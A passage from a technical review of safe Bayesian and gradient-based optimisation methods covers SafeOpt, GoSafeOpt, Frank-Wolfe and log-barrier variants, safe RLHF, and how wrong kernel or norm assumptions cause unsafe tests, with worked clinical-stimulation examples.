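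In a simulated clinical trial of two drugs, toxicity rose with both doses while the benefit peaked at intermediate doses. M-SafeOpt tested no unsafe doses, and its average regret fell over the run. SafeOpt-MC kept testing poor doses near the safety boundary, so its average regret stayed higher. In a version of the task that asked for the best dose of one drug at every dose of the other, both algorithms made good final recommendations, but SafeOpt-MC gave the simulated participants worse doses during the trial.

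*Safety by Design* (2026) also assumes that a zero action is always safe and that cost rises with the size of the action. It constrains the noisy cost incurred in each round, whereas most of this literature constrains the average cost. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) considers a finite list of options and does not use a GP. It splits the regret bound into one term for safety and one for ordinary learning. There seems to be no lower bound on regret for the GP problem with a safety constraint, so it is unclear how much of the extra regret from the constraint a better algorithm could avoid.

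### Reaching separate safe regions

Monotone safety also means that the clinician can reach any safe setting by starting at zero amplitude and turning it up. In many problems, safety is not monotone. Two groups of robot controllers may be safe while all the controllers between them are unstable, in which case SafeOpt will never leave the group it starts in.

SafeOpt treats a trial as something that runs to the end once it has begun. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, use the fact that an engineer can watch a robot during a trial and intervene. Testing an uncertified controller is acceptable if a backup controller can take over before anything goes wrong. GoSafe has three stages:

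1. It runs SafeOpt from the robot's normal starting state, meaning its initial positions and velocities.
2. It tests certified controllers from other starting states, to learn which controllers can safely take over from which states.
3. It tries uncertified controllers. If the robot reaches the edge of the states with a known backup, the backup takes over. If the trial finishes without an intervention, the new controller joins the safe set, and the first two stages explore the region around it.

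GoSafe's safety guarantee has the same form as SafeOpt's. Its guarantee of finding the best controller overall also requires that controller to keep the robot within the states that have a known backup. Otherwise the backup will interrupt the controller every time, even if the controller would have been safe.

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe by tuning two controller gains on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a rotating arm has to keep upright. They ran the first stage for 20 trials and the second for 100 before searching globally. The backup interrupted most of the global trials, but the search found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. The pole never fell. Two runs of constrained expected improvement found a similar controller in only 28 and 18 trials, but with 10 and 7 failures. Avoiding failures took more than 100 extra trials here, and the gain over SafeOpt was small.

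The second stage becomes impractical when the state has more than about three variables. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) removed this stage by reusing data from ordinary safe trials. If controller a completes a trial safely, then the rest of the trial was also safe from any state z along the way. The robot's future depends only on its current state and controller, so a is a valid backup whenever the robot is in state z. A single trial can therefore provide backups for hundreds of states.

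During a global trial, the new controller may continue as long as some recorded state z_s, with its controller a_s, satisfies

ℓ(a_s) ≥ L_z (‖z − z_s‖ + Ξ)

for every constraint. Here ℓ(a_s) is the lower bound on that controller's safety margin, L_z is the Lipschitz constant with respect to the state, and Ξ is the furthest the state can move between two readings. If a robot arm's backup is certified to stay 10 cm from a wall, L_z is 2 and Ξ is 1 cm, the arm may move up to 4 cm from the recorded state before the backup takes over.

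This rule needs more assumptions than SafeOpt. The engineer must be able to measure the state and must know L_z and Ξ. Safety must also depend on the worst moment of the trial, such as the closest approach to a wall. The method does not cover a limit on a total, such as the heat that builds up in a motor, because the totals before and after the switch could each stay below the limit while their sum exceeds it. In nerve stimulation, switching to a weaker current may not stop a seizure that has already begun.

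In simulations of a robot arm with two adjustable parameters, GoSafeOpt found the separate safe region and came within 0.007 of the best value on a grid. SafeOpt hardly improved on its starting point. About 0.1% of GoSafeOpt's trials were unsafe, all of them during local exploration. In a second simulated task with four parameters, GoSafeOpt had no unsafe trials. Constrained expected improvement performed about as well on that task but averaged more than 15 unsafe trials per run.

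Sukhija and colleagues then tuned three gains on a real robot arm that had to follow a path near a wall. All 150 trials were safe, but that is too few to rule out a 2% failure rate. GoSafeOpt found a better controller than a version of SafeOpt designed for larger problems, and it followed the path more closely than the manufacturer's settings did. Two of the three gains GoSafeOpt chose were at the upper limit of the search range, so a wider range might have contained an even better controller.

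### More parameters need more trials

SafeOpt in its basic form computes bounds for every option on a list. With 20 values for each parameter, the list quickly becomes too long as parameters are added. The number of trials needed can also grow exponentially, so a faster computer would not solve the problem. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) prove in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* that safe expansion is complete after a number of trials proportional to (β√d / ε)^d. The last column of the table gives this expression for β = 2 and ε = 0.4.

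| Parameters d | Options on the grid | (β√d / ε)^d |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 50 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 64 million | 3.4 million |
| 10 | 10 trillion | 1 trillion |

Real searches take far fewer trials, but hardware experiments have mostly involved few parameters. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies that used Bayesian optimisation to tune controllers on real hardware, and the vast majority tuned fewer than ten parameters. Simulation studies of high-dimensional Bayesian optimisation typically tune more than 100.

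LineBO, an algorithm by Kirschner and colleagues, avoids the grid by searching along lines. It chooses a line through the current best option, optimises safely along it, then repeats from the new best point. Each search has only one dimension, so the computation stays manageable. The method still needs many trials, between 400 and 1,000 in the original experiments according to Wang and colleagues. That is too many when each trial takes minutes and wears out the hardware.

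Wang and colleagues reduce the number of trials by changing the kernel. The usual squared exponential kernel multiplies one factor per parameter, so two options are closely related only if they are similar in every parameter. The simplest additive kernel adds the factors instead. Suppose two controllers have the same value for one gain, with a factor of 1, and very different values for five others, with a factor of 0.1 each. The product is 0.00001, so testing one controller provides almost no information about the other. The sum divided by six is 0.25, so what is learned about the shared gain carries over.

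This simple version assumes that each gain has a separate effect, so it could wrongly certify two high gains that are each safe alone but unstable together. The full kernel in the SafeCtrlBO algorithm adds the products of all pairs, triples and larger groups of factors, so it can represent such interactions. This takes more computation, which SafeCtrlBO partly offsets by looking for expanders only on the boundary of the safe set. That change cut the time to choose each test from about 48 seconds to 28.

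On standard test functions with two, six and ten parameters, none of the safe methods violated the threshold in 100 runs per function. An unconstrained method found better options but violated the threshold in about 7%, 19% and 63% of its trials.

On a real motor, each method tuned six gains in five runs of 100 trials. The best SafeCtrlBO controller scored 28.8, compared with 11.7 for the initial controller, 23.7 for a version of StageOpt adapted to many parameters, and 21.4 for a similarly adapted version of SafeOpt. But SafeCtrlBO violated its thresholds 39 times, as often as the SafeOpt version, while the StageOpt version violated them 61 times. These counts include performance thresholds as well as safety limits. The additive kernel improved the result but did not make the search safer. Its advantage is also mainly empirical, since the bound in the guarantee for safe expansion still grows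 exponentially with the number of parameters.

Another way to reduce the number of trials is to borrow data from a similar problem. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* does this for mobile phone antennas, where evaluating one setting can take a day. To tune an antenna's tilt, its CoSBO algorithm first uses existing data on another parameter, such as beamwidth, to find the most correlated antenna. It then takes ten data points on tilt from that antenna and runs SafeOpt-MC. The model treats the borrowed data as less certain than measurements from the antenna being tuned.

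In simulations of 15 networks, CoSBO reached the best tilt about seven trials sooner than SafeOpt-MC, which would save a week in a real network. For beamwidth, it was only slightly ahead in the early trials. Data from the least correlated antennas neither sped up nor slowed the search.

With borrowed data, a learner can also find separate safe regions without a backup controller. In one run, CoSBO started with three regions and explored all of them. But until the antenna has been measured in a region, the evidence that the region is safe comes from a different antenna and may not hold for this one. A clinician who borrowed comfort data from an earlier patient would run the same risk.

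## Gradient methods for unknown linear and smooth constraints

GP methods need many trials in high dimensions partly because a GP allows the constraint to take almost any smooth shape. The alternative is to assume a simple shape, such as the linear relation that lets SGP-UCB learn about strong currents from weak ones. With d currents, a linear safety limit has only d + 1 unknown numbers. The learner then doesn't need to map the safe region. It repeatedly finds a direction that improves the reward and takes a step that way without crossing the limit.

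Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour (2019), in *Safe Convex Learning under Uncertain Constraints*, built such a method for linear constraints, called Safe Frank-Wolfe. Fereydounian, Mokhtari and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Learning under Uncertain Objectives and Constraints*, extended it to a wider class of problems as Reliable Frank-Wolfe. Both methods minimise, so f is now a cost, the reward with its sign reversed. They learn from two sources, which the literature calls oracles:

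- The gradient oracle returns ∇f(x), the slope of the cost with respect to each setting, either exactly or with noise that averages to zero.
- The feasibility oracle returns y = Ax − b plus noise, with one number for each constraint.

Each row a of A, with its entry in b, describes one constraint, aᵀx ≤ b. The margin b − aᵀx is positive when x is inside the limit. The feasibility oracle therefore measures how far x is from each limit, which is much more informative than a yes-or-no answer.

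A clinician cannot measure a gradient directly but can estimate one by running more tests at neighbouring settings. Both methods also need a safe starting point, a bounded safe region and sub-Gaussian noise.

### Safe Frank-Wolfe

The method adapts an algorithm that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956 for problems with known constraints. At each step, the algorithm replaces the cost with a straight-line approximation, finds the point in the permitted region where that approximation is lowest, and moves part of the way there. When the region has flat sides, the lowest point is a corner. Safe Frank-Wolfe does the same with an estimated region:

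1. Around the current point x_t, it tests 2d points, one a distance r0 above and one a distance r0 below in each setting, and takes several readings at each.
2. It fits A and b by least squares to all the readings so far.
3. It finds the corner ŝ_t of the estimated region that minimises ∇f(x_t)ᵀs.
4. It moves to x_{t+1} = x_t + w_t(ŝ_t − x_t), with w_t = 1/(t + 2).

Suppose a clinician sends currents x1 and x2 through two electrodes, in units chosen so that the patient tolerates any total up to 1. The cost is f = (x1 − 1)² + (x2 − 0.5)². It is lowest at (1, 0.5), but the total there is 1.5, which is above the limit. The best safe setting is (0.75, 0.25), with a cost of 0.125. At the start, the clinician knows only that the currents cannot be negative and that (0.2, 0.2) is safe.

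With r0 = 0.05, the clinician tests (0.25, 0.2), (0.15, 0.2), (0.2, 0.25) and (0.2, 0.15). Suppose the readings average −0.569 at each of the two points with the higher total current and −0.667 at each of the other two. Raising either current by 0.1 raises the reading by 0.098, so both slopes are 0.98, and the fitted limit is 0.98x1 + 0.98x2 ≤ 1.01.

The gradient at (0.2, 0.2) is (−1.6, −0.6). The estimated region has corners at (0, 0), (1.03, 0) and (0, 1.03), where the straight-line approximation gives 0, −1.65 and −0.62. The method moves toward (1.03, 0) because it has the lowest value, although that corner is unsafe. The first step covers only half the distance, so the patient never experiences the unsafe corner. The step ends at (0.615, 0.1), where the total is 0.715, and the cost falls from 0.73 to 0.31.

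At the new point the gradient is (−0.77, −0.80), so the best corner is now (0, 1.03). A one-third step toward it leads to (0.41, 0.41), and the cost rises slightly, to 0.36. Such zigzags are normal for this method. With these step sizes, each x_t is the average of the starting point and all the corners chosen so far, and this average approaches the best point as the corners balance out.

### Why the readings must grow

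Each step towards a corner on the true boundary multiplies the margin by 1 − w_t, so after t steps the starting margin of 0.6 has shrunk to 0.6/(t + 1). Error in the estimated corner shrinks it a little more. If the clinician never refined the first estimate, every estimated corner would lie 0.031 beyond the limit, and the twentieth step would end outside it.

To prevent this, the error has to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/t, as the margin does. The error of an average shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of readings, so the total number of readings has to grow roughly as t². Usmanova and colleagues prove that, with enough readings, every x_t is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. They also show that if the cost is convex, the method comes within ε of the best safe cost after about 1/ε steps and d³/ε² feasibility readings, ignoring constants and logarithms. A cost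 is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points.

Those constants are large. For the paper's own test problem, the formula requires about 160,000 readings over 15 steps with two settings, and 16 million with 20 settings. The researchers therefore also tried an adaptive version, which keeps taking readings until the data certify the next point. A point x passes if

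âᵀx − b̂ + φ · s(x) ≤ 0

for every constraint, where â and b̂ are the fitted values, s(x) is the standard error of the fit at x, and φ is a multiplier with the same role as β. The adaptive version needed far fewer readings because the formula assumes the worst case, in which all tests surround the same point. In practice the tests move with x_t, and readings that are further apart determine a slope more accurately. For the same reason, Safe Frank-Wolfe did better in a simulation than a method that took all its readings near the start and then optimised.

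### Noisy gradients and non-convex costs

Reliable Frank-Wolfe keeps the tests and the least-squares fit but allows noisy gradients and costs that are not convex. To reduce the noise, it updates a running estimate of the gradient:

g_t = G_t(x_t) + (1 − ρ_t) · (g_{t−1} − G_t(x_{t−1}))

Here G_t(x_t) and G_t(x_{t−1}) are noisy gradients at the new and old points, with the same random error. Their difference measures the change in the gradient largely free of noise, so the method can use it to update the old estimate for the new point.

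In the example, the true slope for x1 changes from −1.6 to −0.77 in the first step. Suppose the old estimate was −1.5, which is off by 0.1, and the new random error is 0.3. The readings are then −0.47 at the new point and −1.3 at the old one. With ρ = 0.5, the updated estimate is −0.47 + 0.5 × (−1.5 + 1.3) = −0.57. Its error is 0.2, compared with 0.3 for the new reading alone.

This works when the user can measure two points with the same random error, for example by computing both gradients from the same batch of data. The clinician cannot reproduce a patient's moment-to-moment variation, so they would have to average over more tests.

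When the cost f is not convex, the method looks for a point x where the linear approximation of f can't decrease much further within the safe set. The largest possible decrease is the maximum of ∇f(x)ᵀ(x − v) over all safe points v. It is 1.16 at (0.2, 0.2) and zero at the best setting. The method guarantees a value below ε only on average, for a point drawn at random from those visited. This guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's because the value can also be below ε near a poor local optimum.

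The table gives the published counts, without constants and logarithms.

| Method | Cost | Gradients | Gradient readings | Feasibility readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Frank-Wolfe | Convex | Exact | 1/ε | d³/ε² |
| Safe Frank-Wolfe | Convex | Noisy | 1/ε³ | d³/ε² |
| Reliable Frank-Wolfe | Convex | Exact | 1/ε | d²/ε² |
| Reliable Frank-Wolfe | Convex | Noisy | 1/ε² | d²/ε⁴ |
| Reliable Frank-Wolfe | Non-convex | Exact | 1/ε² | d²/ε² |
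| Reliable Frank-Wolfe | Non-convex | Noisy | 1/ε³ | d²/ε⁴ |

For ten settings, a non-convex cost and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 100 gradients and 10,000 feasibility readings if the gradients are exact, and 1,000 gradients and a million feasibility readings if they are noisy. For non-convex costs, the gradient counts match the best known rates for problems with known constraints. By this count, not knowing the constraints requires extra feasibility readings but no extra gradients.

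### Geometric shrinkage

To reach those gradient counts on non-convex costs, Reliable Frank-Wolfe takes longer steps, with w_t = 1/√(t + 2) for exact gradients. Longer steps use up the margin faster, but Fereydounian and colleagues use a new argument, geometric shrinkage, to show that they are still safe.

The argument starts from the fact that the new margin is a weighted average:

margin(x_{t+1}) = (1 − w_t) · margin(x_t) + w_t · margin(ŝ_t)

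The next task is to find a lower limit for the margin at the estimated corner ŝ_t. Tighten every constraint by an amount τ, which gives a slightly smaller region. Every point of the smaller region has a margin of at least τ. The corner ŝ_t is at most e + cτ away from that region, where e is the estimation error and c depends on the region's shape. If L is the largest Lipschitz constant of the margins, then

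margin(ŝ_t) ≥ τ − L(e + cτ)

The paper rescales the constraints so that Lc = 1/2. The right-hand side becomes τ/2 − Le, which is positive once there are enough readings, so the margin cannot reach zero.

The rescaling step appears to be a mistake. Multiplying A and b by a constant leaves the region unchanged. It also multiplies L by that constant and divides c by it, so Lc stays the same, and Lc is never below 1. In the example, tightening all three constraints by τ moves the corner at (1, 0) to (1 − 2τ, τ), a distance of √5 · τ. With L = √2, Lc is at least 3.16. The conclusion also cannot be right, because a true corner has zero margin however accurately the clinician estimates it.

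Without this argument, the longer steps are not safe in general. Suppose the error in the example starts at 0.031, always has the same sign, and falls as 1/√(t + 1), as it would with equal batches of readings. With the longer steps, the margin falls from 0.6 to 0.154, 0.053, 0.017 and 0.003, and the fifth step is unsafe. More readings per step would only delay this, because the margin shrinks faster than any power of t. For a convex cost with exact gradients, the published schedule begins with a full step to the unsafe corner at (1.03, 0). The improvement from d³ to d² in the table seems to depend on the same rescaling.

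The violations would be small, about the size of the estimation error. A simple remedy would be to choose the corners from an estimated region tightened by a margin. Alternatively, the method could use the check from the adaptive version of Safe Frank-Wolfe and shorten any step that fails it. The safety proof for Safe Frank-Wolfe with its original steps of 1/(t + 2) is unaffected because it does not rely on the shrinkage argument.

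### Safe iterates but unsafe test points

Even a correct proof covers only the points x_t. Both papers explicitly allow the tests around these points to lie up to r0 outside the safe region. The best setting is often on the boundary, so the tests tend to cross it as the search nears that setting. At (0.75, 0.25), two of the four test points have a total above 1. The patient feels a test as much as any other stimulation, so a guarantee that leaves out the tests is incomplete for the clinician.

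A smaller r0 reduces the overshoot but makes the slopes harder to measure. If single readings have a standard deviation of 0.1 and r0 = 0.05, estimating a slope with a standard error of 0.02 takes 5,000 readings at each test point. With r0 = 0.005 it takes 500,000, because the required number grows as 1/r0².

Usmanova and colleagues suggest tightening each constraint by at least L · r0, so that a test just outside the tightened region is still inside the real one. For r0 = 0.05, this lowers the limit on the total current from 1 to 0.93 and raises the best achievable cost from 0.125 to 0.163. The user has to know an upper bound on L to choose how much to tighten, and the starting point must satisfy the tightened constraints.

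### Regret under linear constraints

Linear constraints also allow guarantees on the total loss when the cost function changes from round to round. These guarantees bound the regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed safe choice in hindsight. *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints* (Chaudhary and Kalathil, 2021) proved regret of order T^(2/3) over T rounds for a method that starts from a known safe action and, with high probability, is safe in every round. *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints* (Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh, 2024) reduced this to about √T under the same assumptions. Over 10,000 rounds, the two rates are roughly 464 and 100, ignoring constants.

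Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, also achieve √T regret for linear constraints. Their bound for more general constraints depends on a measure of how hard safe learning is, and they prove that this dependence is unavoidable in the long run.

### Log barriers for curved limits

If the limit is curved, a straight-line fit near one point can be badly wrong further away. Log-barrier methods assume only that the constraints are smooth, meaning that their slopes change at a limited rate. Write α_i(x) = g_i(x) − h_i for the margin of constraint i. The method adds a penalty to the cost that grows without limit as any margin approaches zero:

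B(x) = f(x) − η Σ_i ln α_i(x)

Its gradient is

∇B(x) = ∇f(x) − η Σ_i ∇α_i(x) / α_i(x)

In the two-electrode example, the margin is α = 1 − x1 − x2. With η = 0.1, the penalty adds 0.17 to each component of the gradient at (0.2, 0.2), where the cost contributes −1.6 and −0.6. At a margin of 0.01 it would add 10, so the next step would move deeper into the safe region. The weight η determines how close to the limit the search ends. For η = 0.1, B is lowest at a margin of 0.153 and a cost of 0.213. For η = 0.01, the margin is 0.019 and the cost is 0.135, close to the optimum of 0.125.

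A long enough step could still cross the barrier. *Log Barriers for Safe Non-convex Black-box Optimization* (Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour, 2019) therefore limits each step to a length of α/(2L), where α is the smallest margin, so that no margin can shrink by more than half in one step. The method estimates gradients from the differences between nearby tests, which it keeps close enough to x_t to be safe too. This removes the main weakness of the Frank-Wolfe guarantee.

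The follow-up method, LB-SGD, from Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, uses a less cautious limit on the step length:

step length ≤ α / (2|θ| + √(αM))

Here θ is the rate at which the margin changes in the direction of the step, and M limits how fast the slope can change. Suppose the margin is 0.04, L = √2 and M = 1. For a step parallel to the boundary, θ = 0 and the new rule allows a length of 0.2, while the old rule allows 0.014 in every direction. For a step straight towards the boundary, the two rules allow almost the same length.

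If every step halved the margin, the iterates would never cross the boundary, but the steps would soon become too short to make progress. The proof therefore also assumes that near the boundary there is always a direction that increases all the small margins at once. Convex constraints with a safe starting point inside the region always satisfy this assumption. The barrier then keeps every margin above a fixed multiple of η, which shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints. If the small margins can grow at rate L/2, the multiple is about 0.02 for one constraint and 10⁻¹⁰ for five.

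### The cost of dividing by a small margin

The barrier's gradient divides by the margin, so noise distorts it most at small margins, where accuracy matters most. An error of size e in a margin α changes 1/α by about e/α². If the search ends at margins of about ε, they must be measured to within about ε². Averaging reaches that accuracy with about 1/ε⁴ readings at each step, and the method takes about 1/ε³ steps, so it needs about 1/ε⁷ readings in total.

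Estimating gradients from function values adds a factor that depends on d, the number of settings. The 2019 method had a bound of d³/ε⁷, but its definition of a good solution allowed larger errors when a constraint strongly affected the optimum. The later paper lists its bound as d³/ε⁹. LB-SGD needs d²/ε⁷ readings for non-convex problems, d²/ε⁶ for convex ones and d²/ε⁵ for strongly convex ones, where the objective curves upwards at or above some minimum rate. If the constraints are known, a comparable method solves convex problems with d²/ε³ readings. At ε = 0.1, the bound for the safe convex problem is therefore 1,000 times larger. Usmanova and colleagues knew of no lower bound for the safe problem, so part of this factor may come from the method.

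The simulations used far smaller batches, only a few readings per step, with very little noise. On a convex problem with four settings, LB-SGD needed fewer readings than LineBO and a version of SafeOpt. The difference in computing time was larger. LB-SGD took 0.8 seconds, compared with 213 for the SafeOpt version and 41 for LineBO. On a non-convex problem, LB-SGD did better than SafeOpt and about as well as LineBO, but on such problems it finds only a local optimum.

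Two related methods do not use a barrier. *Safe Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization Using Quadratic Local Approximations* (2022) uses smoothness to construct a small, guaranteed-safe region around the current point and minimises the cost within it. *Safe Zeroth-Order Optimization Using Linear Programs* (2023) addresses problems that may be non-convex by solving a series of linear programs.

### Approaching the limit through a price

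Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safe Primal-Dual Optimization with a Single Smooth Constraint*, avoid dividing by the margin altogether. Their SafePD algorithm charges a price λ for using up the margin and minimises

f(x) − λ · α(x)

In the two-electrode example, the minimum for a given multiplier λ is at (1 − λ/2, 0.5 − λ/2), so the total current is 1.5 − λ. Any λ of at least 0.5 gives a safe setting, and λ = 0.5 gives the best one. At λ = 0.8, for instance, the minimum is at (0.6, 0.1).

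Ordinary primal-dual methods also adjust the weight on the constraint, but they raise it in response to violations, which is too late for a safety limit. SafePD starts with a high weight and lowers it in steps small enough that it never drops below the critical value. As it moves from one minimum to the next, it uses the Lipschitz constant to keep the settings it tries within a ball around the last safe minimum.

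The table compares the number of noisy gradient and value readings that each method needs.

| Problem | LB-SGD | SafePD, one constraint | SafePD, several constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | 1/ε⁵ | 1/ε² | 1/ε³ |
| Convex | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁵ |
| Non-convex | 1/ε⁷ | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁷ |

For a convex problem with one constraint and ε = 0.1, the bound falls from a million readings to 10,000. With several constraints, there are several Lagrange multipliers, and the set of safe combinations no longer has a simple shape. SafePD then treats the smallest margin as a single constraint and smooths out its kinks. This raises the bound by a factor of 1/ε, which cancels the advantage for non-convex problems.

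*Zeroth-Order Constrained Optimization from a Control Perspective via Feedback Linearization* (2025) instead steers the search towards points that satisfy the constraints, including equality constraints. Points on either side of an equality constraint violate it, so such a method cannot in general guarantee that every test is safe.

### Barriers based on human judgements

The log-barrier methods described so far need numerical measurements of cost and safety. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces these with human judgements. Its algorithm, ZO-LBPG, adjusts the d parameters of a policy. The policy assigns probabilities to possible actions, such as a language model's responses. Evaluators compare pairs of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. Comparisons cannot show where the safety threshold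 lies, so evaluators also judge whether individual responses are safe enough.

The algorithm uses an assumed curve, such as the logistic curve in StageOpt's comparison model, to convert the share of "safe" answers into a margin. It averages these margins over many responses, subtracts an allowance for error, and divides by the result. An underestimated margin makes the barrier push harder, so the remaining error is on the safe side. But if evaluators are more lenient than the assumed curve implies, all the margins will be too high, and the allowance does not cover that error.

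To estimate gradients, the algorithm must run slightly altered policies, which Chen and colleagues also require to be safe. It runs the original and altered policies with the same random seed, so their responses differ only where the policy change affects them, which removes much of the noise from the comparison. It also draws a new direction of change for each pair of responses, because an estimate from a single direction is accurate only on average and cannot be used to certify a particular step.

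With high probability, every policy the algorithm runs satisfies the constraints. The constraints apply to a policy's average harmlessness, so a policy that satisfies them can still give some harmful responses. The guarantee requires about 1/ε⁶ + d³/ε⁵ responses and 1/ε⁸ + d⁵/ε⁷ human judgements.

Chen and colleagues tested ZO-LBPG on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, training only eight parameters. Simulated evaluators supplied about 157 million judgements in a full run of 300 steps. Over three runs, no policy had a negative estimated margin, and helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74. An ordinary primal-dual method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies had negative estimated margins. Its policies with positive margins averaged 2.86, so there were safe policies more helpful than ZO-LBPG's final one that ZO-LBPG's cautious steps had not reached.

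## Safety violations when the assumptions are wrong, and the repairs

Every guarantee so far depends on inputs that the user must supply before the first test. For the GP methods, these are the kernel with its length scale, the noise level R, the norm bound B and often the Lipschitz constant L. The multiplier β can be calculated from these, but most implementations set it to a constant instead. In their 2026 review, Stenger and colleagues give 2 and 3 as typical choices, and an early version of GoSafeOpt used 4. Fiedler and colleagues ran simulations to measure how often a fixed β, or a wrong value of B or the length scale, leads to an unsafe test.

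### How often SafeOpt fails

Fiedler and colleagues first checked the bounds without an optimiser. They generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with norm 10, and drew 10,000 noisy data sets of 100 measurements from each. They fitted a GP with the correct kernel to every data set and checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the prediction everywhere. On average, a function left this band for 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets.

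The standard deviation of this count was 3,882, close to 4,453, the maximum possible with that average. So for most functions the band must have failed either almost every time or almost never.

A failed band does no harm where the optimiser never goes. All the paper's measurements were in one quarter of the range, so many of these failures probably occurred far from any data. The next experiment matters more because it ran SafeOpt itself. For each function, the researchers set the safety threshold slightly below the function's average value and gave SafeOpt a Lipschitz constant 10% above the steepest slope. They ran each version 10,000 times on each of the 100 functions. In the last column of the table, 0% means that the option finally recommended was only just safe, and 100% means that it was the best option overall.

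| Version of SafeOpt | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Proved formula, B = 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Proved formula, B = 10 (the true norm) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Proved formula, B = 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

The figures the paper emphasises match the column for the worst function, on which SafeOpt with β = 2 broke the constraint in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. The researchers replaced the constant with the determinant form of the multiplier and called this version Real-β-SafeOpt. It had no unsafe runs with the true norm and 1,338 with a norm of 2.5.

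With B = 2.5, SafeOpt's failure rate on the worst function was 13 times the level permitted by δ = 0.01. The average failure rate of 0.859% is misleading because it falls within that limit, while the guarantee applies to each function separately. The researchers used the correct kernel and a valid Lipschitz constant, which a real user might not have.

### Why nobody can supply the norm

Real-β-SafeOpt solves the problem only if the user knows the bound B. In a 2025 summary for control engineers, Fiedler and colleagues conclude that there is currently no way to derive a reliable bound from ordinary engineering knowledge.

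The mathematics of the norm helps explain why. For a kernel that depends only on the distance between options, the squared norm is proportional to

∫ |F(ω)|² / K(ω) dω

where ω is frequency and F and K are the Fourier transforms of the function and the kernel. For the squared exponential kernel, K(ω) falls as exp(−ω²ℓ²/2), so even a faint high-frequency component adds a great deal to the norm. With a length scale of 50 μA, a ripple in comfort that repeats every 50 μA has about 1,600 times the norm of an equally high ripple that repeats every 100 μA. Its slope is only twice as steep. A clinician may have a view on how quickly comfort can fall, but experience with patients says little about the frequency content of the curve.

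Measurements can show that B is too small, but no finite number of them can show that it is large enough, because the function could have a narrow dip between two tested settings. Most other kernel methods avoid this problem because their algorithms never use the norm's value, although their convergence proofs need it to be finite.

Choosing a very large B guards against this problem but can make it impossible to certify new currents. In the stimulation example, once B exceeds about 6.2, a single test at 100 μA no longer certifies even 100 μA. The clinician can still repeat the test, since 100 μA is in the seed set. But if the stimulator moves in steps of 1 μA and B exceeds 50, no number of tests at 100 μA will certify the next step, because a function of norm 50 can have a comfort of 1.0 at 100 μA and 0 at 101 μA.

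Much smaller errors can also stop a search. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a bound five times the true norm leaves SafeOpt with no option it can certify. In Fiedler and colleagues' simulations, a bound twice the true norm prevented 68% of runs from starting.

### A wrong length scale

The kernel can also be wrong. Suppose the clinician assumes a length scale of 50 μA, but the right value for this patient is 25 μA. After one test at 100 μA, the assumed model with β = 2 gives a cautious estimate of 0.001 at 123 μA and certifies that setting. With the correct length scale, the estimate at that setting is −0.87.

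A surprisingly low measurement at 123 μA would not correct this error. It would change the predicted mean, but the posterior variance does not depend on the measured values, so the band at other settings would stay just as narrow unless the clinician changed the kernel.

Fiedler and colleagues tested such errors with Matérn kernels. When the GP's length scale was four times the true one, 12.57% of all Real-β-SafeOpt runs were unsafe. The paper also reports 943 unsafe runs out of 10,000 (9.43%) for the worst function. One of these figures must be wrong, since the average cannot exceed the worst case, but even 943 is far more than the 100 that δ = 0.01 permits. A length scale one fifth of the true value mainly made the search less effective. Using a squared exponential kernel for functions from a Matérn kernel made almost no difference to performance as long as the length scale was right.

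Badly chosen GP settings have also caused safety violations outside simulations, as Wischnewski and colleagues reported in a 2019 study cited by Stenger and colleagues. In ordinary Bayesian optimisation, users often re-estimate the length scale during the search, choosing the value that makes the data most probable. Stenger and colleagues warn that this can produce values that contradict what engineers know, and recommend a prior that rules out extremes. In safe optimisation, the estimated length scale may also be too long, because the first tests all lie close to the seed, where the function may be nearly flat.

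Many studies therefore fix the kernel in advance, most often a Matérn kernel with a short length scale. It remains unclear how to choose that length scale for an unknown function. An algorithm for ordinary Bayesian optimisation avoids the choice by shortening the length scale as it runs, so that the model eventually becomes flexible enough, but a safe search needs a valid model from the first test. Tokmak and colleagues point out that the algorithm also offers no safety guarantee and no way to tell when the model has become flexible enough.

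### The case for a fixed multiplier

Engineers have used fixed multipliers successfully on many real machines. Stenger and colleagues accept that these constants often invalidate the guarantees but say they can still produce useful "cautious" behaviour. Fiedler and colleagues largely agree, and suggest that SafeOpt, as used in practice, is a cautious optimiser that does not enforce a hard safety limit.

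In the simulations, β = 2 also gave better final results than the proved multiplier with the true norm, and it allowed far more runs to get started. If a crash only means repeating a trial, an engineer may accept an unsafe run in 4% of searches in exchange for these improvements.

A short length scale can also make up for a small multiplier. In the stimulation example, β = 2 with a length scale of 15 μA certifies about 7 μA on either side of the first test as safe, which is the same distance as the proved multiplier gives with a length scale of 50 μA. An experienced engineer who sets both by judgement may get sensible bounds, even though no theorem covers them.

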